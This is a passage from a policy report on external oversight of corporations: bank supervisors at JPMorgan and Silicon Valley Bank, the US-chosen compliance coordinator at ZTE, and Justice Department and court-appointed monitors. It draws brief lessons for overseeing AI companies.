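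The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York team had identified risks in the Chief Investment Office years earlier and had recommended a full examination. The team never carried it out, because other work took priority, and did not tell the OCC about its concern.

The examiners had the legal right to see every trade, so wider document access would not have helped much. They needed to notice that an office with a reputation for cautious investment had become a large derivatives trader. An automatic alert for missing reports and repeated limit breaches might have directed them there sooner. A rule requiring independent review of any model change that sharply reduces measured risk, before the bank relies on it, might have done the same.

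### Deference at the New York Fed

Supervisors also need to be willing to confront the bank. In the speech *Clinical supervision* (2026), Woods, the outgoing head of Britain's bank regulator, calls the risk of regulatory capture in banking "unusually high", partly because supervisors and executives both want the bank to stay healthy. Woods therefore considers independence of mind a key quality in a supervisor.

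After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why its supervisors had not done more. Beim and a small team interviewed employees and delivered a confidential report in 2009. They described an institution where staff sought consensus, feared contradicting their superiors and deferred too much to the banks. One employee told them, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire more outspoken people and encourage dissent.

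The report became public through the official inquiry into the crisis, but recordings by Carmen Segarra attracted more attention. Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them in 2014.

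In one recording, a senior supervisor calls a Goldman transaction with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The team planned to press Goldman about whether it had obtained a required approval, but raised the issue gently in the meeting. Afterwards, colleagues discussed whether they had been too forceful.

The New York Fed said it dismissed Segarra because of her performance, and Goldman said it did have a policy on conflicts. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was right. The recordings cover one team at one bank, and reporters selected the excerpts. But they fit what Beim had found in interviews two years before Segarra arrived. They also illustrate cultural capture, since examiners may not want to seem hostile to executives they will soon have to ask for more information.

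In *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), GAO examined the risk of regulatory capture at the OCC, the other main agency. It found that the OCC had policies to protect its examiners' independence, including several levels of review, but weaknesses in its documentation made capture harder to detect. If a team softens a finding after talking to the bank, a reviewer needs to see the original finding and the reason for the change. A complete record lets someone outside the relationship question the decision, although it won't make a timid examiner bolder.

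### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors documented many problems at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) that the bank did not fix. SVB served technology start-ups and their investors, and it had quadrupled in size in a few years. It was not in the Federal Reserve's most intensive programme for the largest banks, and its federal supervisors worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The case is therefore better evidence of how supervisors use their authority than of the value of stationing them permanently in the bank.

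At the end of 2022, 94 percent of SVB's deposits were above the federal insurance limit, compared with about 45 percent across the industry. Customers with uninsured deposits have a strong reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. SVB had put much of the money deposited with it into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Because SVB planned to hold the bonds to maturity, the rules did not require it to deduct the losses from its capital. It reported $15 billion of equity at the end of the year, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion.

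On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning.

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own 2023 review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. Tarullo concludes from the published documents that supervisors concentrated on SVB's procedures for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to how much liquidity it had. In July 2022 SVB fell short of a liquidity requirement based on its own stress test. Its managers described the shortfall as "operational", not "real". The supervisors may have accepted this argument, and they took no action.

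Other signs of trouble were obvious. SVB had no chief risk officer for most of its last year, and it gave up contracts that had protected it against rising interest rates. When its models produced worrying results, it changed their assumptions and carried on. "A redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine," Tarullo writes. Supervisors could have lowered the bank's ratings or begun formal enforcement sooner.

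The official reviews seldom show whether the delay occurred because the examiners closest to the bank hesitated or because senior officials held them back. The Federal Reserve later hired Starling Advisory Group to investigate again. In its first interim review, published in September 2026, Starling blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisory staff, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*.

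EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* summarises both interim reviews. The first found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022. The second found that staff had taken substantial action but had not resolved them, and attributed this to divided authority between the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. Of the four people who had led supervision, three described the job's authority as executive, while one described a federation.

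The remedy depends on whether supervisors knew about a problem or only should have known. Officials who knew needed the authority or courage to act, while those who failed to understand the bonds needed better analysis. Tarullo finds no sign in the published documents that SVB's supervisors grasped how dangerous its interest rate losses were. They understood more about its liquidity, and their delay in acting on it is harder to excuse.

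Barr's review partly blamed looser regulation after a 2018 law and pressure on supervisors to be less assertive. Starling's first review rejected the 2018 law as the cause of ineffective supervision. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes Starling's review as mainly a reassessment of three earlier government reviews. Starling's investigator promised to follow "facts, not politics", but *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026) reported doubts about this before the findings appeared. Tarullo points out that the supervisory problems at the three large banks that failed in 2023 had continued under both Republican and Democratic appointees, which makes it hard to blame the 2018 changes alone.

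### Narrower supervision since 2025

Michelle Bowman, who became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025, has used SVB to argue for fewer findings. In a speech reproduced by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), she said that the dozens of open matters at SVB had not made its supervision effective, and that "more findings do not equal better supervision". The Federal Reserve published new operating principles for its examiners in October 2025. Bowman explained in another speech reproduced by BIS that, under these principles, examiners are to identify material financial risks and require banks to correct them early.

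Other changes reduced the pressure on banks more directly. The Federal Reserve announced plans to cut its supervisory staff by about 30 percent. It also revised its ratings so that a large holding company could fall short in one of three areas and still count as "well managed". The OCC and FDIC proposed to issue "matters requiring attention" mostly for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances and for violations of law. In September 2026, as Congress had required, the agencies raised the asset limit from $3 billion to $6 billion for banks that can qualify for an examination every 18 months, a change that does not affect the largest banks.

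The Federal Reserve is also reorganising supervision into five regions, each under one leader, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). This responds to a problem Starling identified, since a single leader is easier to hold responsible for a delay than a series of committees. The overhaul would also raise the size at which banks face tougher standards.

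Bowman's argument has some merit. A bank with 31 open findings may treat a dangerous shortage of cash as one more item on a long list, and SVB's supervisors did spend too much time on procedures. Banks also complain that examiners make unnecessary demands, and Tarullo thinks they sometimes have good reason. He agrees that supervisors shouldn't quietly raise requirements above the level set by regulation or dictate how a bank organises its management.

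But weak procedures often appear before financial losses do. The London Whale trades repeatedly breached risk limits, and a new model made them look less risky. These seemed like procedural matters until the trades lost $6.2 billion. SVB's capital looked healthy while the bank was altering its models and had no chief risk officer. If examiners have to show that a weakness is already financially material, they may have to wait until it is expensive to fix. It would be better to shorten the list by ranking findings by urgency and attaching an automatic consequence to the most serious ones if the bank misses its deadline.

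What happened at SVB is a weaker justification for the staff cuts. The five largest bank holding companies had $13.2 trillion in assets in 2024, up from $2.3 trillion in 1999, a more than threefold increase after inflation. Over the same period the OCC's examiner workforce grew by about 27 percent, and Federal Reserve supervisory staff grew by about half between 2001 and 2022. Tarullo and Hsu both think AI could eventually help supervisors examine more, but the agencies are cutting staff before showing that AI can replace them.

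Supervisors also face pressure to ease their oversight when the economy is strong, because most people want loans and few worry about a distant banking crisis. In January 2006 the agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky commercial property lending. Members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many of them after heavy losses on commercial property.

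## ZTE: a compliance team chosen by the US government

Large American banks have examiners regardless of their record, but ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, had to accept American overseers because it broke export law, promised to reform and then lied about having done so. In June 2018 the US government agreed to let ZTE buy American parts again if it paid for a compliance team that the government chose. This is probably the closest American precedent for stationing state-chosen agents inside a company that has repeatedly broken the law.

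### Illegal exports and the first settlement

ZTE's products contained American components, so US export law restricted where the company could ship them. Starting in 2010 or earlier, ZTE's most senior managers used front companies to send American electronics to Iran despite US sanctions, according to *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (2022), an order by Judge Ed Kinkeade of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018), which enforces export controls, also describes hundreds of violations involving shipments to North Korea.

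In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to conspiring to export goods illegally to Iran, obstructing justice and lying to federal agents. It separately admitted 380 export violations to the Commerce Department. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2017) put the combined penalty at $1.19 billion, a record for an American export case. ZTE paid $892 million of this, including about $430 million in the criminal case and $361 million to Commerce.

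Commerce suspended the remaining $300 million for seven years. It also suspended a seven-year "denial order", which would have cut ZTE off from American goods, software and technology. ZTE would escape both penalties if it met the conditions. The court put the company on probation for three years and appointed a monitor.

### Bonuses instead of discipline

In two letters to Commerce, in November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE said that it had disciplined the employees responsible or would do so. On 6 March 2018 it admitted that it had made false statements about 39 employees. ZTE had given bonuses to many of the people responsible instead of disciplining them.

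ZTE made the admission itself, but Kinkeade later wrote that the monitor's team had caught the company. ZTE may have confessed because it expected the monitor to report it anyway. The episode is the best public evidence from the case that someone inside a company can uncover what the company conceals in its letters to the government.

Commerce activated the ban on 15 April 2018. ZTE lost its supply of American chips and software and had to halt major operations. President Trump was negotiating a trade deal with China at the time. On 13 May he tweeted that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", and that he had instructed Commerce to arrange it, according to Radical Compliance's *FAQs on ZTE’s Compliance Settlement*.

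ZTE and Commerce signed a new settlement on 7 June that raised the Commerce penalty to $1.761 billion, of which ZTE had already paid $361 million. ZTE had to pay another $1 billion and place $400 million in escrow at an American bank for ten years. It also had to replace its entire board and dismiss its senior leaders within 30 days. Commerce ended the ban on 13 July, after ZTE had paid the $1 billion and funded the escrow, according to the Federal Register's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018).

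### The special compliance coordinator

The new settlement also created a special compliance coordinator, a monitor whom Commerce selects and ZTE pays. "We are literally embedding a compliance department of our choosing into the company," said Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, in remarks that DGA Group's *Sec. Gutierrez and Eric Altbach on the ZTE deal* (2018) quotes in part. In August 2018 Commerce chose Roscoe Howard, a former chief federal prosecutor for Washington, DC.

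The *Superseding Settlement Agreement* between ZTE and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gives ZTE little leverage over the coordinator it pays. He serves for ten years, until June 2028, unless he resigns or Commerce removes him for poor performance. ZTE can argue for his removal, but Commerce decides. The parties expected him to need at least six staff, and ZTE may be in breach if it pays any of them late. ZTE also cannot hire the coordinator or his staff until five years after the order ends.

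The coordinator has "full and complete access" to ZTE's staff, records, computer systems and facilities, as long as the material relates to export law or the settlement. His access extends to ZTE's subsidiaries and affiliates worldwide. If ZTE considers a request unduly burdensome, it must first raise the objection with him. Commerce settles any remaining dispute, and its decision is final.

The settlement provides that nothing in it compels ZTE to waive attorney-client privilege, but in the same paragraph ZTE agrees not to assert privilege over compliance material that the coordinator seeks. A law protects banks when they share privileged documents with supervisors, but ZTE had only a contract with Commerce, so showing the coordinator a legal memo might have exposed the memo in other lawsuits.

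When Commerce requests documents, ZTE can withhold those covered by Chinese state secrets rules, but it must tell Commerce how many it is withholding, describe each one and ask the Chinese government to release it. The coordinator's right of access has no such exception, but ZTE's employees in Shenzhen still have to obey Chinese law. The Chinese government may therefore have decided whether Commerce or the coordinator could see some files.

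The coordinator reports "equally" to Commerce and to ZTE's chief executive and board. He had to report at least quarterly in the first year and must report at least every six months after that, and Commerce can demand more. If he finds credible evidence of potentially unlawful transactions that ZTE has not reported, he must promptly notify both Commerce and the company. He also takes over the annual audits of ZTE's export compliance once the court's monitor leaves. With each audit, ZTE's chief executive and chief legal officer must certify under penalty of perjury that, to the best of their knowledge, the company is complying.

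Reporting to both ZTE and the US government is useful because the coordinator is supposed to improve ZTE's compliance programme as well as check it. But someone who has helped design a programme may be slow to report that it has failed. Nuclear regulators resisted involving their inspectors in managing plants because of a similar worry. The settlement reduces the risk of concealment by letting the coordinator share anything with US agencies and forbidding ZTE to interfere.

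### The suspended ban

The coordinator can report a suspicious shipment, but the settlement does not authorise him to block it. Commerce can respond by taking some or all of the $400 million, revoking ZTE's export licences or imposing a new ten-year ban. Refusing to cooperate fully with the coordinator can count as a breach. ZTE also gave up its right to appeal within the department if Commerce activates the ban, and its right to challenge the settlement in court.

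A suspended penalty fixes a weakness of ordinary fines. Once a company has paid a fine, it has nothing more to lose unless the government brings a new case. Under its suspended penalty, ZTE could still lose $400 million and its American suppliers years after the original offence. The money is also easy to collect, because the escrow agent must hand over whatever amount Commerce demands.

The ban is a less convincing threat because it is so severe. Trump overruled Commerce four weeks after the ban took effect, and ZTE has reason to expect that another president might do the same. American suppliers also lose a customer under the ban. The $400 million is easier to use because it was about a third of ZTE's 2024 profit, enough to hurt the company without closing it. In a settlement with an AI company, a suspended limit on training or releasing new models would probably be a more credible threat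 than a suspended order to shut down.

### The national security objection

Many members of Congress opposed lifting the ban. In May 2018 the Pentagon had ordered shops on military bases to stop selling ZTE phones, citing security. Senator Marco Rubio argued that the main problem with ZTE was espionage, because the Chinese government could force a telecommunications company to spy for it. In June the Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban. In July Trump persuaded lawmakers to drop the plan, The Washington Times (2018) reported.

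Ross replied, "We still retain the power to shut them down again," according to Bloomberg's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018). Commerce also promised that the new team would let the department monitor ZTE's compliance in real time, as AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever* reports.

The coordinator's work addresses the concern about sanctions but not the one about espionage. He checks where ZTE sends American technology, not whether its phones or networks could help China spy on their users. Other parts of the government have dealt with that risk by restricting ZTE's products. The final defence bill barred federal agencies from buying ZTE equipment, and in June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission moved to extend an import ban to older ZTE models, as Deng reported in *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (2026).

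Critics had a stronger point about enforcement. ZTE had violated a settlement, and the president then treated the penalty as something to trade in talks with China. But the ban alone could not have put Americans inside ZTE. The coordinator had a legal basis for access because ZTE accepted him, which it did to get its suppliers back. If the ban had stayed, ZTE might have collapsed or found other suppliers, and would have had little reason to open its files.

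### Two overseers in one company

James Stanton, the Dallas lawyer whom Kinkeade had appointed as the court's monitor in 2017, stayed on after the coordinator arrived. *Reuters, Dow Jones move to unseal ZTE case records* (Freifeld, 2022) repeats Reuters' earlier finding that Stanton had no experience of US export controls when he was appointed, and that Kinkeade described himself as Stanton's mentor. Commerce's announcement described a "rigorous search" for the coordinator, which suggests better protection against favouritism, but Commerce did not publish a list of candidates either.

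In October 2018 Kinkeade found that ZTE's false statements had violated its probation. He extended the monitor's term, which was due to end in 2020, to 22 March 2022 and expanded the monitor's powers to match the coordinator's, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Court Extends ZTE Compliance Monitor's Term to 2022* (2018). For more than three years, ZTE had two outside teams with similar powers checking its compliance with the same laws.

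| | Court-appointed monitor | Special compliance coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | The judge | The Commerce Department |
| Paid by | ZTE | ZTE |
| Reports to | The court, under seal | Commerce and ZTE's leadership |
| Term | March 2017 to March 2022 | 2018 to 2028 |
| Penalty for violations | The court can revoke probation | Commerce can take the escrow money, revoke licences or reimpose the ban |

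Fox (2018), writing for compliance officers, described concerns that the two overseers would clash over ideas and authority. The arrangement was also expensive. Sources told Reuters that the monitor's bills alone sometimes came to millions of dollars a month. But a second overseer can guard against regulatory capture.

The public record shows no open clash between the monitor and the Special Compliance Coordinator, but the Justice Department did leave problems the monitor had raised for the coordinator to assess. By early 2022 the monitor had told the court that ZTE had not set up export compliance programmes at all its subsidiaries and affiliates, that it had failed to correct inappropriate exports of controlled items, and that its computer systems for catching violations were untested or flawed. At a hearing that February, the Justice Department said it was not in a position to assess these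 problems and called them "very appropriate for the Special Compliance Coordinator".

Kinkeade therefore never ruled on them. They were the monitor's most relevant findings, since ZTE was on probation for export crimes, but they reached the judge shortly before the monitor's term expired. The coordinator may already have been working on all three. But the monitor could not make Commerce act, and the coordinator did not report to the judge. A rule requiring each agency to answer the other overseer's findings in writing by a fixed date would have made a warning less likely to go unanswered.

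### The 2022 probation ruling

Kinkeade did rule on a fourth matter, which had little to do with exports. In March 2021 a federal grand jury in Georgia indicted the director of a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey for conspiracy to commit visa fraud. Prosecutors alleged that between 2014 and 2018 he had brought Chinese scientists to the United States on visas for research at the Georgia Institute of Technology, then put them to work at ZTE. An FBI agent testified that the visa holders were rarely in the university's laboratory, and that some were never there. ZTE had paid for apartments near its own laboratory.

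ZTE blamed the university, whose professor had completed the visa forms. It also argued that a parent company was not responsible for its subsidiary's crimes. Kinkeade rejected both arguments. ZTE had promised in its plea agreement that its subsidiaries would commit no felonies, and the Chinese parent had reviewed and funded the payments. On 22 March 2022, the last day of probation, Kinkeade found the allegations true. The standard of proof was lower than in a criminal trial because he was deciding only whether ZTE had violated its probation.

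He did not revoke the probation. He wrote that ZTE had gone from having almost no compliance programme to having one at the parent company and every subsidiary it controlled, and he thought it would not have got far without the monitor. But he doubted how well the programmes worked, and summarised ZTE's record of compliance as "sometimes". The company had cooperated with the monitor at times but stonewalled at others, and had failed to tell the court about the Georgia indictment. The executives whom ZTE dismissed in 2018 had chosen their own successors, and the monitor reported that many of them were still involved in subsidiaries and affiliates.

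Kinkeade also had few penalties left. ZTE had already paid the maximum fine and served five years of probation, the longest term the law normally allows for a felony. It was unclear whether he could revoke the probation and sentence the company again. He complained that this left ZTE with little reason to cooperate, and said he had seen a "cavalier attitude" in the last year of probation.

ZTE's cooperation followed the same pattern. It improved after the court and Commerce punished the company in 2018, and declined around the time of the 2021 indictment, when the court had few penalties left to threaten. Other causes may have contributed, including the company's wish to defend itself against the new charges. But a monitor has little leverage once the court has used up its penalties. Commerce avoided this problem by holding the $400 million and the ban in reserve for the coordinator's entire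 term.

Commerce could arguably have used them after the ruling. The 2018 settlement made compliance with the plea agreement one of its conditions, and Kinkeade had just found that ZTE had broken its promise to commit no felonies. But the ban has remained suspended.

### Secrecy and later investigations

Outsiders cannot tell how much either overseer achieved. The 2017 agreement on the monitor required his reports to be filed under seal, and the court held nearly all its hearings in private. The 2022 revocation hearing was public only because all parties agreed. Reuters and the publisher Dow Jones asked the court in June 2022 to unseal the records. *United States v. ZTE Corporation*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, argues that the public needs the records to judge whether the monitor's appointment and the evaluation of ZTE were fair. ZTE and the prosecutors opposed the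 request.

The settlement requires the coordinator to report to Commerce and ZTE, but it does not require either of them to publish anything. Kinkeade's order does not describe what the coordinator found in his first four years. Without the coordinator's reports, outsiders cannot tell whether he prevented illegal exports, or whether Commerce acted on the three problems that the Justice Department left to him. Some secrecy is reasonable, because the reports may contain trade secrets or evidence for a criminal case. Commerce could still publish the number of violations found, the number corrected and any penalties it imposed.

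The clearest sign of trouble since the monitor left is a bribery investigation. Freifeld and Lynch reported in *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* (2025) that the Justice Department was investigating whether ZTE had bribed foreign officials to win contracts in South America and elsewhere. Their sources said the company might pay more than $1 billion to settle, and that the latest known act of bribery took place in 2018. ZTE said it had zero tolerance for corruption.

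The bribery allegations, even if true, would not prove that the coordinator failed. His job is to check compliance with export controls, and much of the alleged bribery may have happened before he arrived. But one source said Commerce was reviewing whether the alleged bribery also violated the 2018 settlement, which could allow it to take the escrow money and reimpose the ban. Commerce would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

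Meanwhile, ZTE has gained access to more advanced American technology. ZTE Kangxun, one of the two ZTE companies bound by the settlement, has a licence to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which can train and run large AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips, documents show* (2026). If ZTE breaks the settlement, Commerce can now also take away this licence. The licence makes the coordinator's findings more important, but the public cannot see whether those findings influenced the decision to grant it.

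## Monitors imposed by prosecutors and courts

ZTE's coordinator answers to the Commerce Department, but most corporate monitors answer to the Justice Department or to a judge. The practice dates from the mid-1990s, according to Mondaq (2008), which republishes law firms' articles. The monitor is typically a private lawyer, whose team may include accountants or technical experts. The company usually pays for the monitor and the team.

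As well as in deferred prosecution agreements, prosecutors can ask for a monitor in a non-prosecution agreement, in which they file no charges, or in a plea agreement, in which the company accepts a conviction. A judge can also impose a monitor without the company's consent, in a criminal sentence or in an injunction after a civil trial.

### From nomination to the final report

The Justice Department's Criminal Division, which handles many of the largest corporate cases, chooses monitors by a procedure that its then head, Matthew Galeotti, set out in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025). The company proposes three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. Each candidate must certify that they have no interest in the company and have not worked for it in the past two years. The company must promise not to employ the monitor for two years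 after the job ends.

Prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one, or reject them all and ask for more names. A committee of four officials, including an ethics officer, votes on the recommendation. The head of the division reviews it, and the deputy attorney general's office gives final approval. The parties aim to finish the selection within 60 business days of signing the settlement.

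The monitor then drafts a work plan, and the company can comment on it. *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), from Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies, summarises the terms of three recent monitorships, at the commodities trader Glencore, the defence contractor Raytheon and TD Bank. Each had a three-year term and gave the monitor broad access to facilities, internal systems, records and employees. Monitors on such terms typically run their own tests. In a bribery case, for example, a monitor might pick 50 payments to foreign sales agents, ask for the contract and approval behind each one, and interview the managers who signed them.

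A company that withholds documents from its monitor risks being reported to prosecutors. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, wrote in a September 2022 memorandum, *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies*, that monitors should promptly alert prosecutors if a company denies them information or access to employees.

Under the three agreements that Gibson Dunn describes, the monitor sends each report to the company and the department at the same time. The company must adopt every recommendation by a deadline unless it persuades the department to overrule the monitor. This is stricter than the department's original 2008 policy, which let a company refuse a recommendation if it gave its reasons, although prosecutors could hold the refusal against it. Even a binding recommendation doesn't give the monitor power to stop the company's business, which continues while the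 company complies or objects.

Monitors sometimes discover new offences. The policy *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008) lists reasons for a monitor to report them to the government and not the company, including a danger to public health or safety, the involvement of senior managers, obstruction of justice, and a chance for the government to investigate covertly. An on-site agent at an AI company would need a similar rule, since the executives who receive a warning about a dangerous system may have approved it.

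At the end of the settlement, company leaders must personally certify that they have implemented an effective compliance programme. Prosecutors can usually extend the monitorship if the company has not met its obligations, or end it early if it is no longer needed.

### Paid and nominated by the company

Monitors can be expensive. Glencore paid $142 million for two monitors in 2023 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* (2025). In principle, paying a monitor gives the company no influence over them. Craig Morford, the acting deputy attorney general who wrote the 2008 policy, defined a monitor as an independent third party who works for neither the company nor the government. The company also cannot ask the monitor for legal advice.

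The company's power to nominate probably threatens a monitor's independence more than its payments do. Lawyers who want to be monitors again need another company to nominate them, and few companies will nominate someone known for harsh reports. The department can veto a weak candidate, but it normally chooses from the company's list. ZTE did not have this power because the Commerce Department and the court chose its two overseers.

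Hourly billing gives monitors the opposite incentive, since they earn more the more they investigate. Some company officials told GAO (2009) that they had little leverage over the amount and scope of a monitor's work and wanted the department to help. Galeotti responded to such complaints by capping hourly rates and requiring a budget for the whole monitorship. The department must also approve a cost estimate before each phase of the review.

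These controls make it harder for a monitor to run up costs, but also harder to follow an unexpected lead. A monitor who finds suspicious payments in an office the plan doesn't cover may need written approval for the extra cost before looking further. A small reserve for unplanned work would help. The department could also reduce the companies' influence by choosing monitors itself and paying them from fees it collects, much as fees from national banks pay for their examiners.

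### Justice Department policy since 2008

Before 2008, individual federal prosecutors chose monitors without formal guidance. This became a scandal when Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, picked his former boss, former attorney general John Ashcroft, for a monitorship worth tens of millions of dollars. The Justice Department issued Morford's memorandum on the eve of a congressional hearing at which Ashcroft was due to testify, according to WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors* (2008).

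Morford barred chief prosecutors and division heads from choosing or vetoing a monitor alone. He required a committee to consider candidates and the deputy attorney general's office to approve the choice. He also limited a monitor's duties to what was necessary to prevent the company from repeating its offence, and ruled out using monitors as punishment. He told prosecutors to decide whether to require a monitor mainly by weighing the benefits against the cost and disruption.

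Later officials changed how readily prosecutors should impose monitors. About one in three corporate settlements in the five years before October 2018 involved a monitor, according to JD Supra. That month Brian Benczkowski, then head of the Criminal Division, told prosecutors to favour a monitor only where the need and benefit were clear. Monaco told them to have no presumption for or against monitors. In her 2022 memorandum, she asked them to consider, among other things, whether the company had reported its own offence, whether senior managers had taken part in it or ignored it, and whether the company had tested its new controls. She also wanted each agreement that required a monitor to give the reasons.

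Monaco's approach did not lead to a lasting increase in monitorships. The department's Fraud Section imposed five in 2022 but none in 2023, according to Mondaq's *Building trust from day one*.

Galeotti's memorandum of May 2025 made monitors harder to justify. Prosecutors must consider whether the company might commit another crime that significantly harms US interests, whether a regulator can already oversee its reforms, how good its compliance programme is, and whether it can test and update that programme itself. Galeotti sees no need for a monitor if a regulator can oversee the reforms, although a record of crimes under that regulator's supervision is a reason to appoint one. He also described monitorships as collaborative and required the company, the monitor and the department to meet at least twice a year.

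Monitors had become rare by 2025. Gibson Dunn found that the Justice Department's Criminal Division imposed none that year, while Mondaq counts one. The department is now building up its own oversight. A new Corporate Enforcement Section will check whether companies comply with their criminal settlements, as Appel reported in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (2026).

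Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026) reports that the department has also issued guidance on compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI, which the department calls "super intelligence". The quality of a compliance programme is one of the factors in Galeotti's memorandum, so the guidance could influence which AI companies get a monitor if they commit a crime.

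### Monitorships that ended early

In spring 2025 the Justice Department paused several monitorships while it decided whether to end them. Companies and monitors made their cases to senior officials in separate meetings. *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say* (Prentice and Lynch, 2025) cites sources who said that the department's new leaders were sceptical of monitors and that companies were pressing to get rid of them.

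The department released at least three companies that year:

- Glencore had pleaded guilty to bribery and market manipulation. Its two monitorships ended in March, more than a year early. The department cited its "sole discretion" and said it had assessed the facts and circumstances. Glencore credited its progress on compliance.
- NatWest Markets, part of a British bank, had pleaded guilty to fraud in the market for US government debt. Its monitorship ended in September, a few months early.
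- Austal USA, a shipbuilder, also lost its monitor. CryptoRank's *Binance close to DOJ deal* reports that both Austal and NatWest accepted stricter reporting requirements in exchange.

However, the department kept TD Bank's monitor and extended the one at Balfour Beatty Communities, a military housing company that had defrauded the government, until June 2026 to allow more time to test the company's controls, according to Tiger Brokers' *Binance Nears Agreement to Exit US Justice Department Compliance Oversight*. In September 2026 a judge approved a deal to ease the decades-old federal oversight of the Teamsters, a trade union with past ties to organised crime, as Law360's *Teamsters Set To Shed Federal Monitors After Judge's OK* reports.

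Ending a monitorship early is reasonable if the company has fixed its problems, and it gives other companies a reason to fix theirs quickly. But the department gave the public little evidence that Glencore had fixed its problems. It could have published a summary of the monitors' recommendations and stated which ones the company had completed.

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in 2023 to violating money-laundering and sanctions laws. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accepted monitors from both the Justice Department and the Treasury. By September 2025 it was negotiating an end to the Justice Department's monitorship. In early 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Binance employees had found transfers of $1.7 billion to Iranian entities. Senator Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate's investigations subcommittee, then asked the Justice Department whether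 Binance had obstructed its monitor and whether officials had discussed ending the monitorship early (Blumenthal 2026).

By October the department was reviewing whether Binance had complied with its 2023 settlement, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026). Prosecutors in Manhattan had also applied to seize $61 million that they said came from black-market Iranian oil sales. They had not charged Binance or its employees.

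Public reports do not make clear who was monitoring Binance. CryptoRank described the Treasury's monitor as the only one still active, while Daodu wrote in *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (2026) that the exchange was still under a court-ordered monitor.

### Apple and the limits of a monitor's mandate

The Justice Department and 33 states sued Apple for conspiring with five publishers to raise the price of e-books, and in 2013 Judge Denise Cote of the federal court in Manhattan found that it had done so. She ordered Apple to improve its antitrust policies and training and to have an outside monitor evaluate them, although Apple had not agreed to one.

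The government recommended Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, and Cote appointed him in October. Apple could object to the government's candidates but could not nominate its own, according to Midpage's *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015).

Apple and Bromwich began fighting almost immediately. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour and wanted to interview senior executives and board members early on. Apple's lawyers objected in a letter to him, filed in *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al*. They pointed out that Cote's order delayed his review until 90 days after his appointment, and that she had wanted it to rest "as lightly as possible" on Apple's business. The Department of Justice accused Apple of delaying interviews and documents instead of using the order's procedure for settling disputes.

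Apple asked the federal appeals court in New York to suspend Bromwich's work. In February 2014 the court refused, but it limited what he could demand. He could request documents and interview people only on subjects relevant to his task, which was to assess Apple's compliance programme and how Apple taught it to employees. He had no authority to investigate whether employees were breaking antitrust law. Sheedy's *Apple Gets Half A Loaf Of Bread In “Losing” Appellate Challenge* (2014) describes the ruling as a partial victory for Apple.

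Apple also argued that Cote had expanded Bromwich's role and should have disqualified him. The appeals court rejected Apple's challenge in May 2015 in *United States v. Apple Inc*, with Judge Dennis Jacobs writing the opinion. It held that Cote had acted within her discretion in keeping Bromwich, and that the appeals court's interpretation of her order now determined what he could do, according to FindLaw's *US v. Apple Inc* (2015). The judges were nevertheless uneasy that Bromwich had filed a sworn statement alongside the government's papers while Apple was challenging him, since a monitor who works for the court should not appear to take the government's side.

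Bromwich delivered his fourth report in October 2015, as Cote noted in *United States of America v. Apple, Inc. et al* (2015). The Justice Department then recommended against extending his two-year term, because Apple had put a much better compliance programme in place.

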